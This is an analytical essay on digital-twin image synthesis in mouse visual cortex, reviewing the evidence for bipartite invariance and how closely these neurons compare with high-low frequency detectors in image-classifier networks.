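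This approach avoids the errors of a digital twin, but its results depend on which images the generator can produce. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains that one such generator learned to convert the activations of CaffeNet, an image classifier, back into pictures. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce ran two searches in parallel for the same recording site, one using a generator of texture-like pictures and the other using a generator of realistic object pictures. In macaque V1, the texture generator raised firing in all ten experiments and the object generator in none. A researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that V1 neurons could not guide a search.

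In the posterior part of inferotemporal cortex, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 experiments. Their final pictures looked quite different overall but shared local details such as a curved edge, though the resemblance was weak. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of each picture best accounted for the firing, and the maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site, compared with 0.004 for different sites.

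Ding and colleagues adjust pixels directly, without a generator. They blur each adjustment, which discourages fine speckle, so their search is still biased, though much less than a search that uses a generator.

### Twenty images instead of one

Walker and Sinz found that searches from different starting noise converged on the same MEI, and took this as a sign that their neurons had few obvious invariances. They had selected neurons that a linear model also predicted reasonably well, which probably favoured simple cells. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues had already pointed out a more general problem. A complex cell that adds up several simple cells with slightly uneven weights can respond to every phase at more than 80% of its maximum and still respond slightly more to one phase, which most searches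 will find. Finding the same image every time therefore doesn't rule out a nearly complete invariance.

To fix this, they optimized a varied batch of images together, as Schubert and colleagues later did for the high-low frequency detectors. Cadena and colleagues developed their version for units in VGG-19, another classifier trained on ImageNet. Ding and colleagues adapted it to recorded neurons and called the results varied exciting inputs, or VEIs. An early conference abstract on the project, Ding (2022), *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, calls them diverse exciting inputs.

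For each neuron, the search starts with twenty copies of the MEI, each with different noise added, and changes them so as to minimize

$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{MEI}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the twin's predicted response to image $I_i$, and $d$ is the distance between two images, computed pixel by pixel within the area the MEI covers. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the response to the MEI. It is zero once all twenty images reach that level, so stronger responses make no further difference. The second term pushes apart the two images that are currently most alike.

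The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors images that differ from one another. Ding and colleagues ran the search for 3,000 steps at each of many values of λ, and kept the set from the largest value at which every image still met the 85% threshold.

Using the smallest distance rather than the average matters. For example, twenty gratings that differ only in phase have an average pairwise difference of about 95 degrees whether they are split equally between two opposite phases or evenly spaced around the cycle. The smallest difference is 0 degrees in the first set and 18 in the second, so only the smallest difference favors the set that shows the whole invariance.

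Ding and colleagues made some changes to the original method of Cadena and colleagues, who measured distance by the activations in the preceding layer of the network and also favored images that resembled natural ones. For VGG-19 units, Cadena and colleagues required the batch average to reach 90% of the maximum, so a single image could fall below that threshold.

They also checked whether the variety came only from the network's architecture. In one layer of VGG-19, they could increase the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and sometimes a hundredfold, while losing no more than a tenth of the activation. The same architecture with random weights allowed much smaller increases, so training had produced the invariance. Architecture also matters, since ResNet-50, which had learned the same task, showed far less phase invariance in the corresponding layers.

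### The diversity index and its calibration

To compare neurons, Ding and colleagues reduce each set of VEIs to one number, the diversity index:

$$D=\frac{d-d_{\text{simple}}}{d_{\text{complex}}-d_{\text{simple}}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between a neuron's VEIs, and $d_{\text{simple}}$ and $d_{\text{complex}}$ are the same quantity for idealized, noiseless simple and complex cells. An index of 0 means the neuron's VEIs vary as little as those of an ideal simple cell, and 1 means they vary as much as those of an ideal complex cell.

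The lower reference point is needed because even a simple cell's VEIs differ a little. The model simple cell's response falls off as the cosine of the phase shift, so it stays above 85% of its maximum for shifts of up to about 32 degrees either way. VEIs show which image changes a neuron tolerates with a modest drop in response, which is a looser condition than no drop at all.

Noise in real recordings might blur the difference between the two types, so Ding and colleagues simulated 60 simple and 60 complex cells, calculated their responses to 5,000 photographs, and added random variation like that of a neuron's firing. They then fitted a twin with the usual architecture to these artificial recordings and synthesized images from it in the usual way. The simple cells' VEIs kept one phase, while the complex cells' VEIs showed many phases at the same orientation and frequency. This shows that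 the procedure can recover a known invariance from noisy responses without making simple cells look complex.

The mouse neurons had indices spread continuously between these extremes. An intermediate index could come from moderate tolerance over the whole receptive field or from complete tolerance in one half of it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the images, which for many of the neurons suggested tolerance in one part of the field.

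### Does the twin impose its own features?

The twin is a convolutional network fitted to neurons' responses to photographs from ImageNet, the dataset InceptionV1 was trained on. If convolutional networks are inherently biased toward certain features, the twin might attribute those features to neurons that lack them, which would weaken any claim that brains and networks share a feature.

Ding and colleagues repeated the synthesis for 97 neurons from eight mice under six changes.

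| What changed | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting images | MEI plus noise | noise alone |
| Starting weights of the twin | one random seed | another seed, with the twin retrained |
| Number of models | average of four | one |
| Measure of diversity | distance between pixels | difference in the predicted population response |
| Synthesis method | twenty separate images | a small network that generates a continuous family of images |
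| Architecture of the twin | the shared core described above | a different design, from the SENSORIUM competition |

Under all six, a neuron's new VEIs resembled its original ones more than other neurons' VEIs did, and were about as diverse as the originals. The images are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run or one optimizer.

It is weaker evidence against a bias shared by the models. The images only had to resemble a neuron's own VEIs more than a random neuron's, which is a fairly low bar. Ding and colleagues also measured resemblance by how similar a twin predicted the V1 population's responses to the images would be, so the comparison relies on a model. In all six variants, the twin was trained on the same kind of photographs.

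In another check, this time with different training data, Ding and colleagues used three more mice to compare the usual twin with one fitted to the predictions of a different model, which had been trained on responses to movies. The VEIs again matched, but neurons' diversity indices under the two twins had a correlation of only 0.46. It is evidently harder to estimate reliably how much variation a neuron tolerates than which images it prefers.

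The second day's recording is the best protection against a biased twin. VEIs drove their neurons to about 75% of the response to the MEI, while the twin had predicted at least 85%. Ding and colleagues also showed control images that differed from the MEI in random directions. These were closer to the MEI than any VEI was, but they evoked only 55% of the response to the VEIs. Similarly close natural patches evoked 63% of that response. The twin had evidently learned something specific about which changes each neuron tolerates.

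This test can reveal when the twin wrongly predicts that an image will excite a neuron, but not when it wrongly predicts a weak response, because those images are never shown. The loop may therefore miss whole families of exciting images.

### How far to trust a synthesized image

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raise a more general objection to the method in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They cite the 2019 mouse and monkey studies as applications of feature visualization, but their own experiments are on artificial networks. In one, they added a few units to InceptionV1 that detect whether the input is a photograph or an image being synthesized, and switch the output accordingly. They could then make a unit's visualization show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

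Their test on the unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant to the mouse, because nobody has altered a mouse's brain in this way. They synthesized an image for each category in the final layer and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized image's activations were about as different from those of the photographs as an unrelated photograph's were. An image can therefore excite a unit strongly through different intermediate activations than photographs produce. The test covers only the final layer's units. Visualizations of units as early as the high-low frequency detectors may well do better, since there are fewer layers before them in which the activations can differ.

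Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what extreme images can reveal. Suppose an observer knows which images excite and suppress a unit most, and how the unit responds to them. For neural networks in general, and for several narrower classes of function, some unit with the same two images and responses will differ from the observer's predictions by at least half its range on at least one input. The observer's worst-case error is therefore no smaller than if they always guessed the midpoint of the range.

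This result only partly applies to a digital twin, because the twin predicts a response to every image and Ding and colleagues tested those predictions on held-out photographs. The theorem applies more strongly to a person who looks at an MEI and decides what the neuron detects. Twenty VEIs give that person more evidence, but all twenty come from near the top of the neuron's response range, which photographs rarely reach. In the 2019 mouse study, only 1.6% of natural images evoked more than half of the response to the MEI.

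Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and checking them against natural images. In 2026, Ding and colleagues ran such a check, using the twin to screen 41 million crops of photographs for each neuron. About 0.006% of the crops reached 85% of the predicted response to the MEI, and these closely resembled the VEIs but were less varied. Only 37% of the neurons had more than twenty such crops, so for the rest there were few or no photographs to check the synthesized images against.

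## Two-part receptive fields in mouse visual cortex

Ding and colleagues synthesized twenty VEIs for each mouse neuron. For some neurons, the images were nearly identical, as they are for a simple cell. For a small group, they were gratings with the same orientation but different phases, as for a complex cell. For others, which Ding and colleagues call texture cells, the images looked like crops from different places in one larger texture. For many neurons, the images matched in one part of the receptive field and varied in the rest, where they looked like shifted crops of a texture.

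Ding and colleagues call this last arrangement bipartite invariance. The part of the receptive field where the images match is the fixed subfield, and the part that responds to shifted crops is the variable subfield. The neuron is as sensitive to position as a simple cell in the fixed subfield, and about as tolerant of shifts as a complex cell in the variable subfield.

### Building images from two parts

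To test this impression, Ding and colleagues built new images for each neuron from a simple recipe:

$$I=m_V\,T+m_F\,\mathrm{MEI}$$

The masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ cover the variable and fixed parts, and together they fill the area of the neuron's MEI. The fixed part keeps the content of the MEI, and the variable part shows $T$, a random crop from a texture synthesized for that neuron. If the neuron is bipartite, every crop should excite it.

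To separate the two parts, the computer starts with the pixels that differ most among the neuron's VEIs and expands the variable part through candidate sizes containing between 20% and 60% of the total variance. It synthesizes a new texture for each size. A larger variable part makes the images more varied but usually weakens the response, so the computer picks the size with the highest harmonic mean of response and variety. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. For scores of 1 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.6.

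This procedure returns a fixed part and a variable part for every neuron, even one with no such division, so the split alone is not evidence that the division is real. The evidence comes from how well the two-part images work compared with images built in other ways.

Ding and colleagues also summarize each neuron with a bipartite invariance index. Let $r(u)$ be the twin's predicted response when the variable part covers a share $u$ of the receptive field. The index is the area under this curve:

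$$\mathrm{BII}=\int_0^1 r(u)\,du$$

In these invented examples, the response to the MEI is set to 1. If a neuron tolerates shifts everywhere, its response stays at 1 and it scores 1. If the response falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the variable part grows, the score is 0.5. If a neuron tolerates shifts in exactly half of its field, its response might stay at 1 until $u=0.5$ and then fall steadily to 0, which gives a score of 0.75. The study's median scores were 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

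Despite its name, the index does not identify bipartite neurons. Complex cells get the highest scores, and a neuron whose response falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, with no sharp division, scores 0.75.

### Responses recorded in the mouse

The table gives the main results from showing the synthesized images to the mice. The last column matters because the percentages have different baselines.

| Images shown | Response | As a share of the response to |
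|---|---|---|
| VEIs | 75% | the MEI |
| Fixed part plus texture crops | 86% | the VEIs |
| Texture crops over the whole field | 31% | the VEIs |
| MEI with the fixed part masked out | 74% | the full MEI |
| MEI with the variable part masked out | 33% | the full MEI |
| Two-part images with random photograph patches in the fixed part | 55% | the intact two-part images |
| Two-part images with another neuron's texture in the variable part | 74% | the intact two-part images |

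The figure for the VEIs comes from 500 neurons in eight mice. In two mice, Ding and colleagues also showed ten individual VEIs per neuron, twenty times each. Of these 1,490 images, 274 evoked a response significantly below 85% of the response to the MEI. From this they estimate that a single VEI typically evokes between 64% and 73% of the MEI response, so the neurons tolerate the changes only approximately.

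The strongest evidence for two parts is the gap between 86% for the two-part images and 31% for texture crops over the whole field. If these neurons tolerated shifts everywhere in the field, the texture crops should have worked well, but they mostly failed. The comparison slightly favours the two-part images because they contain a piece of the MEI, and a neuron will respond to an image that is mostly its MEI whether or not its receptive field has two parts. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the neurons whose two-part images consisted mostly of the fixed part, and the responses were still strong.

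The masking results show that the variable part contributes more to the neuron's response than the fixed part. Hiding the variable part leaves a third of the response, while hiding the fixed part leaves three quarters. The masks had soft edges that left some of the hidden part visible, so both parts probably contribute more than these numbers suggest.

Replacing a part had a different effect from masking it out. When random photograph patches replaced the fixed part, 55% of the response remained, compared with 74% when that part was masked out. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it suggests that the wrong pattern in the fixed part can suppress the neuron. In the variable part, another neuron's texture left 74% of the response, while masking left only 33%. Ding and colleagues describe the content of both parts as highly specific. That seems a bit strong for the variable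 part, since most of the response remains when the texture changes. However, the borrowed textures were also designed to excite V1 neurons and may have had a lot in common with the originals.

Another possibility is that a neuron responds equally to two VEIs only because the mouse's eyesight is too poor to tell them apart. To test this, Ding and colleagues picked two VEIs for each of 149 neurons, showed each image twenty times, and trained a classifier to identify which of the two was on the screen using the activity of all the recorded V1 neurons. The median accuracy was 80%, against 50% for guessing. V1 therefore contains information that distinguishes the two images, although the experiment did not test whether the mouse could use it.

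Most of these neurons were atypical of V1. In nine of the fourteen mice in the main experiments, Ding and colleagues chose neurons whose VEIs were unusually varied for the size of their receptive fields. In the other five, they chose at random from the neurons that responded reliably and that the twin predicted well, which made up about 79% of the neurons in a recording. They report that the results also held in this broader sample.

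### Other explanations for the two parts

If the fixed part also tolerated shifts, replacing it with a second texture should work about as well. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the study's April 2025 preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, reports the result of this test in the twin. Images with two independent textures were slightly more varied, but their predicted response was only 69% of that to the standard two-part images. The standard images therefore don't succeed simply because they have more parts than a single texture.

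A harder alternative to exclude is that these neurons are ordinary mixtures of simple and complex cells, with no spatial division at all. To test it, Ding and colleagues blended the MEI and a texture over the whole receptive field:

$$I=m_{\mathrm{MEI}}\big[(1-c)\,T+c\,\mathrm{MEI}\big]$$

Here $m_{\mathrm{MEI}}$ is the mask for the whole field. The recipe describes a simple cell at $c=1$, a complex cell at $c=0$, and a mixture of the two in between. According to the preprint, the best blends reached 88% of the two-part images' predicted response and 75% of their variety. The two-part recipe does better than the blends, but by a smaller margin than it does against texture alone, and only in the twin. Ding and colleagues conclude that the spatial division is necessary. A more cautious reading is that the division describes these neurons better than a uniform mixture does.

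Many visual neurons have a central region that drives them and a surround that only modulates the response. The two parts of a bipartite field do not seem to be this centre and surround. Ding and colleagues mapped the centres by flashing light and dark dots, each 7 degrees across, on a grid of positions. Neither part had a consistent position relative to the centre, whereas one should have consistently coincided with it if the parts were centre and surround. Ding and colleagues also cite a companion study in which the surround extended well beyond the MEI, while both parts of a bipartite field lie inside it.

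Eye movements that the twin fails to correct for could make a neuron look tolerant to shifts, because the same image would land in a slightly different place each time. To test this, Ding and colleagues trained separate twins on trials with small eye movements and trials with large ones, and another on only the steadiest third of trials. The VEIs were very similar, and the bipartite invariance index did not differ significantly between the twins. An eye movement also shifts the whole image, so it is hard to see how it would make only one part of the field look tolerant.

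Mixed signals are a more serious concern, because the microscope measures light from closely packed cells and a neuron's recording could include some light from a neighbour. If the signals of a simple cell and a complex cell with adjacent receptive fields were mixed, they would look like a single bipartite cell. Ding and colleagues checked this in six other mice using Neuropixels probes, thin needles with many electrodes that detect individual electrical spikes. They recorded 364 units from layer 2/3 of V1, the upper layers that the microscope had also scanned.

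A spike-sorting program labels some of these units as single neurons and others as mixtures of several. The single neurons had diversity and bipartite indices similar to those from the microscope. Ding and colleagues add in the preprint that the mixtures had higher indices, so contamination does raise the indices. Among the single neurons, however, the indices did not rise with a standard sign of contamination, the number of spikes that followed each other too closely to come from one cell.

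This check partly depends on the imaging data. Because each session recorded so few neurons, the twins worked better when they started from a core already trained on the microscope recordings, which raised the median normalized correlation from 0.64 to 0.73. The check also covers only indices computed from synthesized images, while the experiments that showed images back to the same neurons used the microscope.

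### Finer pattern in the variable part

The two parts also tend to differ in spatial frequency. Frequency is difficult to measure directly in a small, irregular patch, so Ding and colleagues compared the neuron's ordinary two-part images with images in which crops of the variable part's texture also filled the fixed part. If the texture-filled images have a higher median frequency, the texture must be finer than the pattern it replaced.

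This was true of about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons from six mice, and the reverse was true of about 5%. The larger percentage is 76.5% in the paper's text and 77.0% in its figure legend. The preprint has 76.5% in both places, so the text probably kept an older number. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences, in opposite directions, so the procedure does not seem to produce the preference by itself.

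That result is for synthesized images. To test natural patterns, Ding and colleagues inserted 10,000 random crops of bird photographs into one part of the MEI, left the other part unchanged, and calculated the twin's responses. Finer crops tended to weaken the predicted response when placed in the fixed part (median correlation −0.14) and strengthen it when placed in the variable part (median 0.09). The correlation had the expected sign in 79% of neurons for the fixed part and 65% for the variable part.

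These effects are small. Squaring the medians shows that the fineness of a crop accounts for only about 2% and 0.8% of the variation in a typical neuron's response. This is not surprising, since a crop can have the right frequency but the wrong orientation or position. According to the preprint's methods, the analysis included only neurons with a significant correlation, but with 10,000 crops, a correlation of about 0.02 is enough to be significant. The preference for finer pattern in the variable part is common across neurons, but it poorly predicts how any one neuron will respond.

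### Boundaries in photographs and gratings

A neuron that prefers fine texture on one side of its receptive field and a coarse pattern on the other might respond to the boundary between an object and its background. Ding and colleagues looked for this in 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked the outline of each bird. They passed more than a million crops through the twin and took the 100 that excited each neuron most, along with 100 random ones.

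They scored how well each crop's outline matched the division between the two parts of the neuron's receptive field. A score of 1 means the variable part falls exactly on the bird and the fixed part on the background, and 0 means the reverse. Among crops that contained a boundary, the exciting ones scored significantly higher than the random ones for 51% of neurons, significantly lower for 5%, and not clearly differently for the other 44%.

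Birds and backgrounds differ in many ways, so Ding and colleagues made a second collection in which they kept the outlines but filled the bird and the background with gratings. They made two million images of each of four types: one grating throughout, or two gratings that differed only in orientation, only in spatial frequency, or in both. For each neuron, they found the crop with the highest predicted response.

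For 99.1% of neurons, the winning crop came from a type with a boundary. The gratings differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. In contrast, 83.3% of the simulated simple cells and 75% of the simulated complex cells preferred a single grating. Three of the four types have a boundary, so choosing a type at random would give one with a boundary 75% of the time, which is well below the rate for the mouse neurons and far above the rate for the simulated cells.

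In total, frequency differed across the best boundary for 77.5% of neurons, and orientation differed for 59.9%. Frequency is the more common cue, but for more than a fifth of neurons, the best boundary had the same frequency on both sides.

The percentages treat a neuron that responds 1% more strongly to its best boundary than to its best single grating the same as one that responds twice as strongly. It is also doubtful that the test separates spatial frequency from brightness. One cycle of the coarse gratings was about 16 to 58 degrees wide, so a small part of a receptive field might contain only a fraction of a cycle, which looks like a plain light or dark patch. Even if the two gratings have the same average brightness over the whole image, brightness can still change abruptly inside the receptive field. Some of the preferred boundaries may have been partly ordinary brightness edges.

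The gratings also help explain the result with real birds. The variable part tended to line up with whichever region had the finer grating, whether that was the bird or the background. The neurons, or at least their digital twins, therefore respond to the finer pattern rather than to the object itself. In photographs, the bird is often sharper and more detailed than the background, which may be enough to produce the alignment. Ding and colleagues note that people also tend to see the finer of two regions as the object, and suggest that mice and primates may share a strategy for separating objects from backgrounds.

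All the results in this part of the study come from the twin. Ding and colleagues showed the mice two-part images built for their own neurons, and these contained the frequency difference, but they do not report showing the mice the grating boundaries. Doing so would be a fairly direct test, because the twin gives a specific best crop for each neuron and a best single grating to compare it with.

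### Wiring between the neurons

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell gets its tolerance by combining input from simple cells that prefer different phases. More generally, neurons might become more tolerant at each step of a circuit. To look for this increase in V1, Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset from one mouse. Researchers recorded more than 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched movies, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and traced the connections.

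That mouse never saw the 5,100 photographs used in the other experiments, so Ding and colleagues used an indirect twin, which is fitted to the predictions of a model trained on responses to movies. They had checked this kind of twin in three other mice, where its VEIs drove neurons to 80% of their response to the MEI. The bipartite indices from the indirect and usual twins had a correlation of 0.66. The diversity indices, on which the main wiring result depends, agreed less well.

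The analysis covers 19 neurons that send signals, 570 that receive them, and 706 connected pairs. Axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, don't reach all cells equally, so Ding and colleagues needed control pairs that could have connected. They used 18,162 pairs in which the axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, without forming a synapse.

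Connected neurons preferred slightly more similar images than control pairs did. Their MEIs had an average similarity of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the controls, on a scale where 1 means identical. This agrees with earlier evidence that neurons with similar preferences tend to connect.

The result about tolerance is less secure. The theory predicts that the receiving neuron in a connected pair is more tolerant than the sending neuron. Its diversity index was on average 0.16 higher in connected pairs, but it was also 0.14 higher in control pairs. Most of the difference therefore arises because the 19 sending neurons were less tolerant than the cells around them, and only the remaining 0.02 is specific to connected pairs. Ding and colleagues report a P value of 0.04 for that 0.02, while the preprint gives the same averages with a P value below 0.0001, so the apparent strength of the evidence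 depends heavily on the calculation.

They also found that less tolerant neurons formed more synapses for each millimetre that their axons ran alongside other neurons' dendrites (rank correlation −0.49, P = 0.03). This correlation is based on only 19 data points, and by the usual approximation the true value could lie between about −0.05 and −0.77.

The 706 pairs share 19 axons from one animal, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Ding and colleagues adjusted for differences between the 19 neurons but then resampled individual pairs, which treats pairs with the same axon as separate observations. Another set of 19 neurons might well give a different answer. Ding and colleagues call these findings the first evidence of a hierarchy of invariance among individual neurons within one layer of one area. That seems fair if "evidence" means a first hint, but it is too early to treat the hierarchy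 as established.

The wiring data also don't yet explain how a neuron's receptive field comes to have two different parts. The 706 pairs include 570 receiving neurons, so each has just over one known input on average. A natural guess is that a bipartite neuron combines shift-tolerant inputs in one part of its receptive field with inputs that don't tolerate shifts in the other. Testing this would require identifying many inputs to the same neuron, which Ding and colleagues expect to become possible as tracing of the MICrONS tissue continues.

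### How many neurons have two parts

Ding and colleagues write that "many" neurons are bipartite but set no threshold for counting them. Neither the diversity index nor the bipartite index separates the mouse neurons into distinct groups, so "bipartite cell" describes a pattern that some neurons show more clearly than others. The variable part had the finer pattern in 77% of neurons, but this is not the share of neurons that are bipartite, because the procedure had already divided every neuron's receptive field in two.

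The recipe is also deliberately simple. It assumes a sharp boundary between a part that tolerates shifts and a part that doesn't, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out interactions between the two. They studied tolerance to shifts of a texture and expect mouse neurons to have other kinds of tolerance too.

VEIs describe only a neuron's strongest responses, which may represent some neurons better than others. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* analyses recordings from macaques and mice. Twins predicted how neurons in mouse V1 and two neighbouring areas would respond to 200,000 images. Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images, but a substantial number had responses spread much more evenly. For these neurons, twenty images that evoke strong responses leave out much of what the neuron does.

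All the bipartite neurons found so far are from the upper layers of mouse V1. Ding and colleagues name primates as an important comparison because monkey V1 only partly resembles mouse V1. The outcome is hard to guess because monkeys have much finer acuity. A macaque neuron at the centre of gaze could use frequency differences that mice cannot see, but its receptive field is also far smaller, and two different patterns may fit only in the larger receptive fields of a later area such as V4.

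## Whether the mouse neurons and the network units detect the same feature

Ding and colleagues compare the mouse neurons with the network units in the discussion of their 2026 paper, where they cite the Distill article and point out that both kinds of detector prefer fine pattern on one side and coarse pattern on the other. Their methods cover recordings, digital twins, and simulated simple and complex cells, but they did not test any units from an image classifier. The case for a match therefore rests on two published descriptions, which are based on different measurements.

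### The claim in the preprint and in the paper

Ding and colleagues emphasized the parallel more in their April 2025 preprint than in the published paper. They ended the preprint's abstract by saying that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, which they took to suggest that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits the network units and ends with the method for mapping invariances. In the discussion, they changed the preprint's "striking resemblance" to a close parallel. Both versions include the more cautious conclusion that bipartite invariance with a frequency bias may be common to biological and artificial vision and may help find boundaries.

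Neither version explains the change, though the published abstract is much shorter, so the cut may have been partly for space. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because image classifiers and one area of the mouse brain provide limited evidence for a claim about what governs vision in general. The preprint's sentence about activation also reads like an experimental result, but neither version reports showing a mouse neuron's images to a network unit.

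The likeness also depends on how Ding and colleagues describe the mouse neurons. In the abstract of their first preprint, from 2023, they described the two parts only by their tolerance, as a phase-invariant texture and a fixed pattern. By 2025, they were describing them as a high-frequency texture and a low-frequency pattern, which sounds much more like a high-low frequency detector.

Schubert and colleagues had made a similar guess from studying artificial networks. They ended their article by suggesting that frequency detection might be common in natural and artificial vision, because blur carries information about depth. They had no animal recordings to support this.

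### The properties compared

The last column of the table gives the state of the evidence for each property.

| Property | Network units | Mouse neurons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency contrast | fine pattern on one side, coarse on the other | variable part finer in about 77% of neurons | both |
| Orientation of the boundary | each unit prefers a limited range, and the family covers 360° | no distribution reported | network only |
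| Polarity | each unit prefers one side to be the finer | finer side tends to fall on the variable part | both, but only in the twin for the mouse |
| Inhibition by the wrong frequency | weights of opposite sign on the two sides | weaker predicted response, which may not be inhibition | network only |
| Shift tolerance on the fine side | not measured | strong responses to different crops of a texture | mouse only |
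| Fixed pattern on the coarse side | not measured | response depends on a particular pattern | mouse only |
| How common | 15 of 256 units in the layer | frequency bias in most neurons, no count of bipartite cells | not comparable |
| Processing stage | 29% to 33% of the way through the network | upper layers of V1 | no common scale |
| Use in finding boundaries | strong connections to boundary detectors | twin prefers images with boundaries | indirect in both |

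The frequency contrast is the best match between the neurons and the units. Schubert and colleagues chose their fifteen units because they showed this contrast, whereas Ding and colleagues found it in a random sample of neurons. Ding and colleagues counted a neuron if one set of twenty images had a significantly higher median frequency than another set. A small but consistent difference would pass this test, so the 77% figure doesn't measure the size of the contrast, which may be much weaker in many of these neurons than in the network units.

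Ding and colleagues don't report whether the boundaries between the two parts together face all directions across the mouse neurons, so the neurons can't be compared with the network units on orientation. They could work out which way each boundary faces, because they have a map of the two parts for every neuron they analysed. The two parts also need not be halves separated by a straight line, because the procedure that finds the variable part doesn't require it to lie on one side.

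Frequency may also be only one of several ways the parts of a mouse receptive field differ. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used small patches of drifting grating to test different places within a neuron's receptive field. They describe orientation tuning that varies from place to place, unlike a Gabor patch, which has one orientation throughout. This fits with the twin results of Ding and colleagues, in which the best boundary involved a change of orientation for about 60% of neurons. The network units look more specialized, since their fine and coarse inputs respond to frequency and depend little on orientation. If Fu and colleagues are right about the difference between species, the varied receptive fields of mouse V1 may also be a poor guide to primate V1.

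The evidence on polarity comes from the bird outlines filled with gratings, which Ding and colleagues separated by whether the finer grating was inside or outside the outline. The variable part matched the bird's shape better with the finer grating inside for 66.4% of neurons, and with it outside for 23.4%. Most neurons therefore had the polarity needed for the parallel with the network units, at least in the twin. However, in the synthesized images, the variable part was coarser for only about 5% of neurons, so the two measures give different proportions of exceptions.

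A neuron's preferred polarity does not show how much less it responds to the opposite one. In the network section, the toy detector's response falls from 2 to 0 when its two sides are swapped. Ding and colleagues report which crops excited each neuron most, but not how much the response fell when the fine and coarse sides were swapped.

### Inhibition by the wrong frequency

Inhibition can be read directly from the signs of the network's weights, but not from the mouse data. When Ding and colleagues put finer crops of photographs into the fixed part, the twin's predicted response tended to fall. The fine pattern might inhibit the neuron, or just excite it less than a coarse pattern would.

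To tell whether the wrong pattern suppresses the neuron or just fails to excite it, an experimenter needs to compare that pattern with a blank. Suppose the variable part contains its preferred texture and the neuron responds at 60 when the fixed part is blank. If the response stays at 60 when the fixed part contains a fine pattern, the pattern just fails to excite the neuron. If the response drops to 40, the pattern suppresses it. The variable part has to be exciting the neuron during this test because the response of an almost silent neuron can't drop much further.

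The closest recorded result to evidence of inhibition is the hint of suppression from random photograph patches in the fixed part, but those patches contained a mixture of frequencies. The images from the frequency comparison, in which the variable part's texture also fills the fixed part, would be more suitable. Ding and colleagues used them only to measure frequency. Showing the mice both these images and images with a blank fixed part would be a fairly easy way to test for inhibition.

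*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons that are excited by one feature and suppressed by another. That makes the network's arrangement more plausible in a brain, but it doesn't show whether the suppressing feature in mouse V1 is the wrong frequency in one part of the receptive field. A neuron could just as well be suppressed by the wrong orientation, or by a pattern that covers the whole field.

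### Tolerance to shifts

The two parts of a bipartite neuron differ in tolerance to shifts as well as in frequency. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not suggest such a difference between the two sides of a network unit. The unit's spatial weights for fine and coarse patterns are close to mirror images, so the two sides probably have similar tolerance.

A toy mouse neuron shows what is at stake. Like the toy detector, it is an illustration with invented numbers, and Ding and colleagues do not propose it. Let $H_V$ be the strength of fine pattern in the variable part, wherever its stripes fall, and let $\varphi$ be how far the coarse pattern in the fixed part has moved from its preferred position:

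$$r_{\text{mouse}}=\max(0,\;H_V+\cos\varphi)$$

If the fixed part is blank or contains only a fine pattern, the cosine term is zero. The table compares this neuron with the toy network detector.

| Image | Toy network detector | Toy mouse neuron |
|---|---|---|
| fine on one side, coarse on the other | 2 | 2 |
| same, fine pattern moved half a cycle | 2 | 2 |
| same, coarse pattern moved a quarter of a cycle | 2 | 1 |
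| same, coarse pattern moved half a cycle | 2 | 0 |
| fine pattern on both sides | 0 | 1 |
| fine pattern on one side, other side blank | 1 | 1 |

Both toy detectors respond most strongly to the same image, and their responses to it are equal. Their responses differ when the coarse pattern moves or when fine pattern covers the whole field. Moving a coarse grating by half a cycle swaps its light and dark bands, so a detector that is sensitive to this change is partly a brightness detector. The toy network detector responds only to the amount of coarse pattern.

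Real network units might be less tolerant of shifts in the pattern than the toy one, and may even have a fixed coarse side. Schubert and colleagues varied the orientation and frequency ratio of their synthetic images, but they report no test that moved the pattern on one side. They also don't say whether the light and dark areas on the coarse side stay in the same place across their varied images for mixed3a 136, which we would need to know to compare that side with the fixed part of a mouse neuron. They mention other patterns along the boundary, but suspect that these lie outside the area that affects the unit.

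The toy gives both parts equal weight, but in the recordings from real mouse neurons, masking the variable part reduced the response far more than masking the fixed part. There is better evidence that the fixed part is fixed, because replacing its pattern with crops from a second texture lowered the twin's predicted response by almost a third.

### Numbers, stages and uses

Fifteen units out of 256 is about 6% of a layer, and Entezari and Bair's more generous count in AlexNet is 14%. In the mouse, about three quarters of a random sample had a finer variable part, and almost every neuron's best grating image contained some kind of boundary. The network figure is the share of units that look like clear examples, while the mouse figure is the share of neurons that show a tendency in one direction, so the comparison doesn't show that the mouse has ten times as many high-low frequency detectors.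 A strong preference in a few network units and a weak one in most mouse neurons would produce these figures.

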